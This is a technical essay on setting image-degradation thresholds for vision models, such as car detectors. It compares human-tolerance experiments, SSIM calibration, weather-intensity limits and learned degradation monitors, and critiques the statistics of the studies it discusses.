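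Step 4 differs from the rule printed in the paper, which takes the smallest interval limit with a probability of *at least* 0.05. At low visual change, people are about as accurate as on the originals, so the probability is high. The printed rule would therefore usually stop at the first interval and give a threshold close to 0, but the published thresholds are mostly above 0.6. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues describe the thresholds as points where human performance drops significantly. *Reliability Requirements*, a web supplement to their later work on detectors, also describes a test for a significant drop. The inequality sign in the printed rule is therefore probably a mistake. Because the printed rule returns the interval's upper limit, it is still unclear whether the range ends before or after the interval with the drop.

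### The thresholds

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much smaller. The table gives the highest visual change that people tolerated.

| Transformation | ImageNet: accuracy ($t_c$) | ImageNet: agreement ($t_p$) | CIFAR-10: accuracy ($t_c$) | CIFAR-10: agreement ($t_p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
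| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB (changed colour channels) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

The brightness values in the table do not match the paper's text, which gives 0.8 for accuracy and 0.86 for agreement. An ImageNet photograph with a visual change of 0.84 would be within the table's accuracy limit but outside the text's. For frost, the table and the text agree.

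People tolerated a visual change of up to 0.98 from defocus blur but only 0.48 from colour jitter, so the engineer needs a separate VIF threshold for each transformation to mark the point at which people stop recognising cars. Some of these limits allow severe damage. For example, Sheikh and Bovik's blurred and JPEG-compressed pictures, with visual changes of 0.93 and 0.90, would both be within the limits for ImageNet.

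The difference between the two contrast thresholds is hard to explain. On ImageNet, agreement fell at 0.28, long before accuracy did at 0.77. This could happen if about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell first, and the table gives no margins of error, so chance may account for part of the difference.

### Two requirements for the model

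Each threshold leads to a requirement. *Correctness preservation* means that the model's performance on altered images within the range is at least as good as on the originals. For a classifier, with $m_0$ as its accuracy on originals and $m_{t_c}$ as its accuracy on altered images with a visual change of up to $t_c$,

$$m_{t_c}\ge m_0$$

*Prediction preservation* means that the model keeps its labels. If $s_{t_p}$ is the share of altered images within the range that get the same label as their originals, and $s_0$ is this share among the least altered images, then

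$$s_{t_p}\ge s_0$$

The engineer can check the second requirement on unlabelled footage. But a model can meet it by repeating its mistakes, as with Steinhauser and colleagues' consistency scores.

The paper illustrates the preservation of correctness and of predictions with three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet50 labels one of the three originals and two of the six copies correctly. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it preserves correctness. It does not preserve its predictions, because it gives all three of the least brightened copies the same labels as their originals (100%), but only five of the six copies overall (83%).

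Both requirements compare the model with itself, and human performance only determines how much the images may be altered. A model that answered "not a car" every time would preserve all its predictions. It would also preserve correctness if the altered images contained the same share of cars as the originals. The engineer therefore has to set a minimum accuracy as well.

### ResNet50 under noise

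To check a model, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, altered each photograph within the human-tolerated range and averaged the results over the batches. They call the loss, $\Delta m=m_0-m_{t_c}$, the reliability distance. A model passes if the loss is zero or negative with 95% confidence:

$$\Delta m+1.645\,\sigma\le 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss. For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a loss of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The check gives

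$$0.0045+1.645\times0.0061\approx0.0145>0$$

For prediction preservation, the same calculation gives $0.0011+1.645\times0.0045\approx0.0085$, which is also above zero.

Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 satisfies neither requirement, but the calculation supports only the weaker conclusion that they have not shown compliance. To show a failure in accuracy with the same confidence, the lower limit of the loss would have to be above zero, but it is $0.0045-0.0100=-0.0055$. The data are compatible with a small loss, no loss or a small gain.

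The standard deviation may overstate the uncertainty, though. Hu and colleagues describe it as the spread of results between batches, and an average over 200 batches varies less than a single batch's result. A test based on the uncertainty of the average might show a real loss, but it could not result in a pass, because the measured loss is above zero.

The criterion is also very hard to meet. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a classifier would have to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. ResNet50 was already right on 99.53% of the clean ones, so it could improve by at most 0.47 points. *Download DecompoVision* describes a later version, whose code defaults to 50 batches of 200 images. Accuracy varies less between larger batches, but a model that does exactly as well on altered images as on originals will still usually fail.

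Hu and colleagues applied a more lenient test to people than to models. They treated a change as tolerable for people unless the data showed a decline, but as tolerable for a model only if the data ruled out a decline. By the standard used for people, ResNet50's loss of less than one standard deviation would not have counted. The engineer could reduce this difference by deciding in advance how much loss is acceptable. If she allowed two percentage points, ResNet50 would pass the accuracy check, because 0.0145 is below 0.02.

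### Averages, rankings and other limits

Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 were much larger than ResNet50's on ImageNet. For example, the accuracy of a classifier called RLAT fell by 8 percentage points when the contrast changed.

They also ranked the classifiers by reliability distance and compared this with their ranking by accuracy on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. They regard differences between the rankings as signs of weaknesses that the older datasets did not reveal. But for Gaussian noise on ImageNet, the reliability distances for accuracy range from 0.0011 to 0.0045, a spread smaller than ResNet50's standard deviation, so the order may be due to chance.

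Two of the highlighted differences, both for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, rest on inconsistent figures. RLAT's accuracy fell from 99.27% to 94.43%, so at least 4.84% of its labels must have changed, but the table lists 97.73% as unchanged. RLATAugMixNoJSD was wrong on 0.58% of originals and 3.41% of compressed copies, so at most 3.99% of its labels can have changed, but the table lists 6.35% as changed. Both thresholds for this transformation are 0.60, so the accuracy and agreement figures cover the same range of images.

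A model's average over the whole range can also hide failures near the limit. Suppose a classifier is right on 99.5% of originals, 99.6% of 900 mildly altered images, and 93% of 100 images altered almost to the limit. Its average on the altered images is 98.9%, only about half a percentage point below its accuracy on the originals, but its accuracy near the limit is 6.5 points lower. Hu and colleagues tested people interval by interval, and engineers should test the model the same way. The average also depends on how often each strength occurs in the test. Hu and colleagues chose the settings of each transformation uniformly, and acknowledge that heavy snow, for example, matters less for cars in the tropics.

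The thresholds do not carry over to other kinds of pictures. For frost, people tolerated a visual change of 0.84 on ImageNet but only 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues say an engineer can reuse a threshold only for images with the same characteristics, such as road scenes from the same area and cameras of the same resolution. They tested reuse within ImageNet by recalculating the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no significant difference from the full set. This is a mild test because each subset is part of the full set.

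The viewers also had a simpler task than a driver does. They only had to say whether a picture contained a car, and guessing would be right half the time. A person may recognise a car through frost that hides a cyclist or makes a road sign unreadable.

Repeating the experiment for a new camera need not take much of viewers' time. Hu and colleagues collected 5,000 answers on altered images for each transformation. At about two seconds per answer, that is less than three hours per transformation, plus the time for the originals.

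### From a threshold to a whole curve

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the experiment to 14 transformations and 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories instead of two. The participants gave about 70,000 answers for altered images and 50,000 for originals. Instead of a single limit, Shen and colleagues compare people and networks over the whole scale of visual change, from 0 to 1. They call a network's average performance over this scale its visually continuous corruption robustness. If $a_v$ is its accuracy on images with visual change $v$, the average is

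$$R_a=\int_0^1 a_v\,dv$$

They calculate the same average for consistency, the share of images that get the same label before and after the change.

Two scores then compare a network's curve with the human one. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how much of people's performance the network matches, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how much of its own performance lies above theirs. With $h(v)$ for people's performance and $m(v)$ for the network's,

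$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,h-m)\,dv}{\int_0^1 h\,dv},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,m-h)\,dv}{\int_0^1 m\,dv}$$

Suppose people are right on 90% of images up to a visual change of 0.8 and on 40% beyond it, while a network is right on 80% and 50%, respectively. Average accuracy is 0.80 for people and 0.74 for the network. People lead by 0.1 over four fifths of the scale, so HMRI is $1-0.08/0.80=0.90$. The network leads by 0.1 over the remaining fifth, so MRSI is $0.02/0.74=0.03$. Subtracting one average from the other would not show that the network is better on the most heavily altered images.

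The results for Gaussian noise were similar. None of the 21 networks in the study matched people's accuracy over the whole scale, but the best three, including a large version of DINOv2, were more accurate than people above a visual change of 0.85. YOLOv4, in contrast, had changed its output under noise far too weak to stop people recognising anything. Across all 14 transformations, the networks were furthest behind people on blur.

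The same three networks were at least as consistent as people at every level of Gaussian noise, but this comparison favours the networks. A network normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same picture, so its consistency starts at 100%. The participants never saw two versions of one photograph, so their consistency is again measured as agreement between different people, who sometimes disagree even about barely altered images.

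Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C has almost no images in large parts of the visual-change scale. They divided the scale into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images. For the nine corruptions that both collections share, ImageNet-C covered between 33% and 59% of the scale, while their own test images covered between 59% and 100%. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5. The ranking of two ResNet-50 versions, both trained to rely less on texture, reverses for this corruption when the whole scale is included.

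Giving every part of the scale equal weight is also a choice. Under the 2022 thresholds, people tolerate noise up to 0.91, so most of the noise scale covers changes that do not affect their recognition. The engineer's camera may rarely produce some of these changes, and Shen and colleagues note that she can use weights that suit her application.

People's recognition curves were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and across five kinds of blur. Human measurements made with one kind of noise can therefore be used for another, which reduces the testing needed to set human thresholds. Models still need to be tested on each kind of noise, because above a visual change of 0.8, networks performed better with uniform noise, whose values are equally likely within a fixed range, than with Gaussian noise.

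Further training can bring a network closer to the human curve. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 12,000 altered images, its average accuracy under frost rose from 42.9% to 57.5% and its HMRI from 0.52 to 0.69. They trained and tested on the same kinds of alteration, so the gain may not extend to others. They could measure the improvement against the same human curve, without recruiting new viewers.

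### Thresholds for object detectors

A detector has to find an object as well as name it, and a person may be able to do one but not the other. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, therefore test the two steps separately. Precision for the whole task is the product of the precisions for the steps:

$$\text{precision}_{\text{detection}}=\text{precision}_{\text{location}}\times\text{precision}_{\text{class, given location}}$$

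If 80 of a detector's 100 boxes are in the right place, and 60 of those 80 also have the right class, its precision is $0.80\times0.75=0.60$. Instance segmentation, in which the model also outlines each object, adds a third factor.

According to *Human Experiment*, another web supplement, the human tests covered frost and brightness. To measure outlining on its own, the researchers gave participants the box and the class and had them draw only the outline. Because detection and segmentation share the first two steps, the researchers could use the same answers for both, which they say can cut experiment time by 33%.

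Precision does not account for objects that people no longer find. *Reliability Requirements* therefore describes separate tests for precision and recall, and uses the smaller of the two tolerated ranges. The threshold for the whole task is likewise the smallest of the thresholds for its steps. If people can name objects up to a visual change of 0.9 but locate them only up to 0.8, the detector has to handle changes up to 0.8.

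A detector that meets the requirement for every step also meets the one for the whole task, because a product of positive numbers cannot fall if none of its factors falls. But a detector can meet the requirement for the whole task while failing the one for a single step. If frost lowers the precision for location from 0.80 to 0.72 but raises the precision for class from 0.75 to 0.85, overall precision still rises from 0.60 to 0.61. The guarantee for the whole task assumes that the engineer knows the true precision of each step. If she checks the two steps separately with 95% confidence each, her confidence that both results are right may be as low as 90%.

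Testing the steps separately can show differences that average precision (AP) does not. Two detectors both had an AP of 0.39 for people in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met each requirement, one scored 0.77 for location and 0.84 for class, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. An engineer who mainly wants the car to detect that something is in the road might prefer the second detector, even though it is worse at recognising the object.

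## Thresholds set from a model's own failures

An engineer can record where her model fails and set the similarity threshold there, instead of relying on human viewers. This requires many recorded failures. *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems* (Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj, 2021) compared SSIM with a detector's errors on only five images and twelve modifications, which are too few to settle much.

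### Twelve modified images

Wotawa and colleagues were building software to test a program that inspects riblets, tiny grooves that reduce drag on aircraft. The program should give the same result after a small modification to an image but report an error after a severe one, such as when a broken lamp leaves the image black. An SSIM threshold could separate the two cases, though Wotawa and colleagues did not propose one. The inspection program was not ready, so they tried their software on Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO. The table lists the results by SSIM, highest first.

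| SSIM | Modification | Image | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | Altered pixels | 1 | Mostly right, but distant objects missed |
| 0.87 | Shadow | 4 | Right |
| 0.84 | Brightened | 4 | Right |
| 0.82 | Sun | 5 | Right |
| 0.60 | Snow | 5 | Right |
| 0.55 | Darkened | 3 | One dog labelled as a kite |
| 0.50 | Inverted | 1 | Some objects, such as cars, labelled as boats |
| 0.41 | Fog | 4 | Right |
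| 0.34 | Rain | 5 | Right |
| 0.27 | Blur | 2 | Right except for cars and a policeman |
| 0.05 | Flipped | 3 | Only one object right |
| 0.00 | Affine transformation | 2 | Right except for one car labelled as a boat |

Fog lowered SSIM to 0.41 without causing an error. With the altered pixels, SSIM was still 0.93, but the detector missed distant objects. Fog reduces contrast in nearly every window but can leave the outlines of large objects intact, while distant objects hardly affect the average score. Wotawa and colleagues found "little correlation" between SSIM and the detector's results and called for tests with more measures and detectors.

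If any reported error counts as a failure, there are six failures and six successes. A threshold between 0.55 and 0.60 sorts nine of the twelve cases correctly, and no threshold does better. It rejects the fog and rain images, which the detector got right, and wrongly accepts the image with altered pixels. A threshold between 0.27 and 0.34 also sorts nine correctly, but its three errors are all accepted failures. The data don't support choosing either 0.3 or 0.57 over the other.

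The success has the higher SSIM in 26 of the 36 success–failure pairs, which gives the AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{3+3+5+5+5+5}{36}=\frac{26}{36}\approx0.72$$

Each term is the number of failures that score below one success, starting with rain and fog. An AUC of 0.72 is higher than expected from SSIM's weak results on larger collections, but chance could easily produce it. There are 924 ways to distribute six failures over twelve scores, and 111 of them (12%) give an AUC at least this high. In 220 of them (24%), some threshold classifies at least nine of the twelve cases correctly.

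The same data also cannot show that SSIM and errors are unrelated. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is about 0.42 to 1, which includes values for both a useless predictor and an excellent one. With 100 failures and 100 successes, the margin of error would shrink to about ±0.07.

Testing more images with the same design would not be enough. All six failures are on images 1 to 3 and all six successes are on images 4 and 5, so the image alone predicts every outcome without SSIM. Images 4 and 5 may simply contain easier objects. They are also the only ones with added weather, so we cannot separate the effect of the image from that of the modification. Wotawa and colleagues list results only for modified images, so some of the errors may already have been present in the originals.

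### Calibrating a threshold and testing it

A sounder test would apply every modification to every image and include the unmodified versions. The engineer could then set a threshold as follows:

1. Decide how much performance the model may lose, for example 0.05 of AP, before looking at any scores.
2. Alter labelled images with each transformation at many severities, from barely visible to destructive. Record the similarity score and the model's result for each copy.
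3. Use one part of the images, the calibration set, to fit a curve of performance against similarity. For a classifier, this can be the share of correct labels in each narrow band of scores. AP needs many images, so each point on a detector's curve has to stand for a whole set.
4. Choose the lowest threshold above which the fitted performance is always acceptable.
5. Keep this threshold fixed and measure the loss on images, transformations and models that played no part in choosing it.

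If $\hat P(s)$ is the fitted performance at similarity $s$, $P_0$ the performance on the originals and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated loss, the threshold in step 4 is

$$\tau=\min\{\,t:\hat P(s)\ge P_0-\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } s\ge t\,\}$$

The words "for all" matter because performance may drop and then recover as similarity falls. If a detector fails at an SSIM of 0.8 but happens to work at 0.7, the threshold must stay above 0.8.

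The calibration set also has to be large enough to verify the tolerated error rate. If a classifier makes no errors on 300 independent images above the threshold, the engineer can be 95% confident that its true error rate there is below 1%. With 30 such images, the bound is about 10%. Blurred copies of one photograph are not independent of each other, so they don't count as separate images in this calculation.

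For the same reason, all copies of a scene belong in the same part of the data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a detector that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. Images of one runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-duplicates in both the training and validation sets. The researchers therefore split the images by runway, using 22 runways for training, five others for validation and 79 more for testing.

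The engineer can check whether a threshold works for an unseen transformation by calibrating it on all the transformations except one, such as blur, and then testing it on blur. If it fails, she could set a separate threshold for each transformation, but then she has to know which one has affected the image. Using the strictest of these thresholds for every image avoids that problem but rejects more of the usable images.

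A new model needs its own test. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) studied runtime monitors, programs that watch a model in operation and raise an alarm when its output may be wrong. They stress that an evaluation applies only to a particular model and operating domain, and that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model or in another domain.

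### The cost of each kind of mistake

A missed failure, or false acceptance, is an accepted image that the model gets wrong, and a false alarm, or false rejection, is a rejected image that it gets right. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 calibration images with these invented results:

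| SSIM | Model right | Model wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 392 | 8 | 2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 235 | 15 | 6% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 120 | 30 | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 55 | 45 | 45% |
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 80 | 80% |

A false rejection carries a penalty of one unit, perhaps because the car slows down for no reason. The last three columns give the total penalty when a false acceptance carries a penalty of 1, 10 or 20 units.

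| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost at 1 | Cost at 10 | Cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 0 | 178 | 1,780 | 3,560 |
| 0.6 | 98 | 20 | **118** | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| 0.7 | 53 | 75 | 128 | 605 | 1,135 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 195 | 218 | **425** | 655 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 430 | 438 | 510 | **590** |

The cheapest threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.9 as false acceptances become more expensive, although the images and the model stay the same. If a false acceptance costs $k$ times as much as a false rejection, rejecting a band of scores saves money when its error rate $p$ satisfies

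$$k\,p>1-p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+k}$$

For $k=10$ the limit is 9%, so she rejects the band with a 20% error rate and keeps the one with 6%. Above $k=49$, even the best band has an error rate above the limit, so SSIM cannot make the model worth using and she needs a better score or a better model.

The error rates also depend on the mix of images, so the engineer should weight the calibration frames by how often she expects each condition on the road.

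Guerin and colleagues measure the same trade-off with three quantities. Residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place, availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor, and safety gain is the danger the monitor removes. If all errors are equally dangerous, the threshold of 0.8 has a residual hazard of 23/1,000 = 0.023, an availability cost of 0.195 and a safety gain of 0.155. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.178, the model's error rate without a threshold. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to a monitor for driving.

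Some errors are more dangerous than others. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement may have no consequences, while missing one in the road can be fatal. Guerin and colleagues therefore let the evaluator assign a separate value to each outcome. They also allow for the possibility that a rejection reduces safety, for example by causing an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway.

### Limits on weather intensity

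An engineer could look for the fog intensity at which her detector fails, without using a similarity score. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, did this for seven conditions and four detectors: YOLOv5s, YOLOv11s, Faster R-CNN and a model they call Detectron2, after the software library. They used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO.

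Software added each condition at intensities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. Pettersen and Zhu defined the first failure as the lowest intensity at which the detector's output no longer matched its output on the original image. A match required the same class and sufficient overlap between the old and new boxes. The table gives the average first failure over the images, with the standard deviation in brackets.

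| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.54 (0.25) |
| Rain | 0.62 (0.20) | 0.40 (0.24) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.40 (0.21) |
| Snow | 0.37 (0.18) | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.19 (0.23) | 0.13 (0.20) |
| Shadow | 0.51 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.25) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Sun flare | 0.84 (0.14) | 0.53 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.55 (0.37) |
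| Brightening | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.24 (0.32) | 0.17 (0.28) |
| Darkening | 0.99 (0.02) | 0.91 (0.24) | 0.89 (0.24) | 0.89 (0.28) |

Faster R-CNN tolerated the most transformation in every condition. Brightening never made it fail, while the other three detectors changed their output at an average intensity of 0.25 or less. A measure that ignores brightness, which Jian and colleagues prefer, might therefore suit Faster R-CNN, but it would miss many of the other detectors' failures.

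Pettersen and Zhu conclude that one can expect Faster R-CNN to fail when fog exceeds 0.70. As a safety limit, this is far too high, because 0.70 is an average and the detector has already failed on many images by then. If the first failures follow a bell curve, the intensity at which only 5% of images have failed is

$$0.70-1.645\times0.184\approx0.40$$

For Detectron2, the same calculation gives 0.13 instead of 0.54. Pettersen and Zhu recognise the problem and suggest combining the average with the standard deviation. An engineer with the individual results could read off the 5% point without assuming a bell curve.

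Some of the limits may come from the weather software rather than the detectors. In simulated rain, the confidence of all four detectors dropped abruptly at intensities of about 0.4 and 0.6. The average first failures in rain were close to these intensities, at about 0.40 for three detectors and 0.62 for Faster R-CNN. In simulated snow, confidence fell sharply at the first intensity step and then partly recovered. A detector may therefore fail in light simulated snow and work again in heavier snow. Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether failures persist as intensity rises.

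Pettersen and Zhu's definition of failure also misses some errors. It measures consistency with the detector's output on the original image, as Steinhauser and colleagues' scores do, so a detector can pass by repeating a mistake. It counts only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector that kept finding a nearby lorry would pass even if it no longer detected any pedestrians.

A second experiment measured how training changes the limits, using detectors that find cones on a racetrack. Training on simulated weather raised the average intensity at which the detectors first failed, over the seven conditions, from 83.9% to 89.6% of full intensity. Further training brought no additional gain. The limit for sun flare rose from 65% to as much as 92.5%, but the limit for snow fell from 72.4% to 69.7% even for the best retrained detector. Weather limits, like similarity thresholds, therefore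 have to be measured again after retraining.

A driver cannot yet use an intensity of 0.4 in the software to decide when to take over. Pettersen and Zhu note that someone must first match the software's fog settings to visibility in metres and its rain settings to millimetres of rainfall per hour.

### A learned measure of degradation

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) propose a score that needs no weather measurement or original image. They attach a small network to several layers of a detector and train it to turn each image into a list of numbers that reflects how the image has been damaged, regardless of what the image shows.

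1. Take two different clean photographs and apply the same random sequence of alterations to both, such as blur followed by noise and compression.
2. Train the network to give these two photographs similar lists, and to give photographs with different alterations dissimilar ones.
3. Make the task harder by cutting out the centre of each altered picture and enlarging it, which loses resolution. The network has to separate these enlarged versions from the uncropped ones.
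4. Average the lists of many clean photographs to get a reference point.
5. Score a new image by its distance from this point. With $z(x)$ for the image's list and $\mu$ for the reference point, both scaled to length 1, the score is

$$S(x)=1-z(x)^{\top}\mu$$

A higher score means more damage. The trained network runs alongside an unmodified detector, because training the detector's own layers for this task made detection worse. Detectors work best when image damage doesn't affect them, but the trained network has to be sensitive to it.

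Becker and colleagues set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate on clean validation images. They do not use recorded detector failures, so the images the threshold flags are unusual, but the detector does not necessarily fail on them.

Unlike the AUC used so far, theirs is the chance that a degraded image gets a higher damage score than a clean one, whether or not the detector is right. The table gives results for COCO photographs with corruptions from robustness tests, similar to those in ImageNet-C.

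| Score | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distance, with YOLOv10-m | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Classifier trained to separate clean from degraded | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| BRISQUE | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Confidence of a RetinaNet detector | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| ARNIQA's quality score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The learned distance is the best score at every severity, but the classifier in the second row, which was trained on the same kinds of damage and uses the same detector layers, comes fairly close. Much of the learned distance's advantage over the quality measures therefore seems to come from training on degraded images, and a smaller part from how Becker and colleagues arrange those images.

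Real weather was harder to detect. On a collection of road images, the AUC for separating clear weather from bad was 0.69 for heavy snow, 0.77 for dense fog and 0.79 for heavy rain. Adding simulated weather to the training raised these figures to 0.72, 0.82 and 0.87. Becker and colleagues had kept only images with strong visible weather. For light snow in another collection, the AUC without simulated weather in training was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

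A monitor with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. The YOLOv10-m version missed 26% of images at severity 1 and 9% at severity 5 when its threshold was set to accept 95% of clean images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 frames have severity-1 damage. The monitor would flag about 74 of them, but also 495 of the 9,900 clean frames, so only 13% of its alarms would be for damaged images.

### Degraded images and failed detections

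Becker and colleagues also tested whether the alterations that their score best separates from clean images are the ones that harm detection most. They used 24 alterations from image-quality research, each at five severities, and compared the AUC for each of the 120 conditions with YOLOv10-m's relative loss of mAP. The Spearman correlation was 0.85 and the Pearson correlation 0.41. The Pearson correlation is much lower because the AUC cannot exceed 1, so once the score separates nearly all degraded images from clean ones, the loss of mAP can keep growing while the AUC barely changes.

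The Spearman correlation is well above the 0.68 expected from merging the 24 lists of severities at random, so the score contains some information about which alterations do more harm. But this is a group-level result, and the alterations resemble those used to train the monitor.

Corruptions designed for robustness tests generally reduced YOLOv10-m's mAP more than those from image-quality research. Becker and colleagues explain that robustness corruptions disrupt the structure of objects more, while quality researchers imitate plausible flaws that often leave objects intact. An engineer who calibrated a threshold only on the quality-research corruptions could set it too low for the robustness ones. Severity 3 may not mean the same in both collections, so the comparison depends partly on how their designers chose the levels.

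The learned distance does not reliably show the severity of the robustness corruptions. It rose at every severity step for only 5 of 19 corruptions. For Gaussian noise, it tended to fall slightly as the noise grew stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between severity and average distance. The AUC for this noise was already 0.999 at severity 1. A threshold on the distance can therefore detect that an image is noisy, but it cannot separate noise that makes the detector fail from noise that does not.

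The opposite problem occurs with brightness. The AUC was only 0.55 at the mildest level of brightening, although three of Pettersen and Zhu's detectors changed their output early as brightness increased. The two papers use different brightness scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Becker and colleagues therefore describe their score as a warning that imaging conditions have changed, not as a calibrated predictor of failure. An engineer could make it one by calibrating it the same way as SSIM, using her detector's recorded errors instead of the clean-image false-alarm rate.

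### What a deployed camera can measure

SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with its original, but a camera deployed on a car has no originals for its frames. An earlier frame is a poor substitute because the car has moved. Alternatives to these measures need different information.

| Threshold on | Needed to set it | Needed for each new frame |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM or LPIPS | Labelled originals and altered copies | The frame's original |
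| Weather intensity | Simulated weather, matched to real measurements | Visibility, rainfall or a similar measurement |
| Simple image properties | Ordinary training images | The frame |
| Learned damage score | Clean and altered images | The frame and the detector's activations |

Compression is an exception because a car that compresses its video before sending it briefly has both the original and compressed frames. It can calculate the SSIM between them and compress a frame less if the score is too low. This controls only the damage from compression, because a faithful copy of a foggy original still has a high SSIM.

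For other kinds of damage, the engineer has to set a threshold on something else the car can measure. A weather limit requires suitable sensors or a weather service and cannot account for a dirty lens or a scratched windscreen.

Dario and colleagues' monitor calculates a frame's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags the frame if any of the four lies outside the range that covers most of the training images. If each range leaves out 1% of those images, the monitor flags between 1% and 4% of them, depending on how many fall outside more than one range. Like Becker and colleagues' threshold, these ranges describe the input, not the detector's errors. Dario and colleagues point out that a model can be right on unusual images and wrong on ordinary ones, so they add a separate monitor that examines the detector's internal activations.

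Becker and colleagues found that the learned score increased the average time per image by about 4%, from 14.82 to 15.47 milliseconds. Users may need to set a new threshold when they change cameras and retrain the small network when they change detectors.

The detector's own confidence is also available for every frame, but it can fail when the damage is severe. If thick fog hides every car and pedestrian, the detector may output no boxes, just as it would for an empty street.
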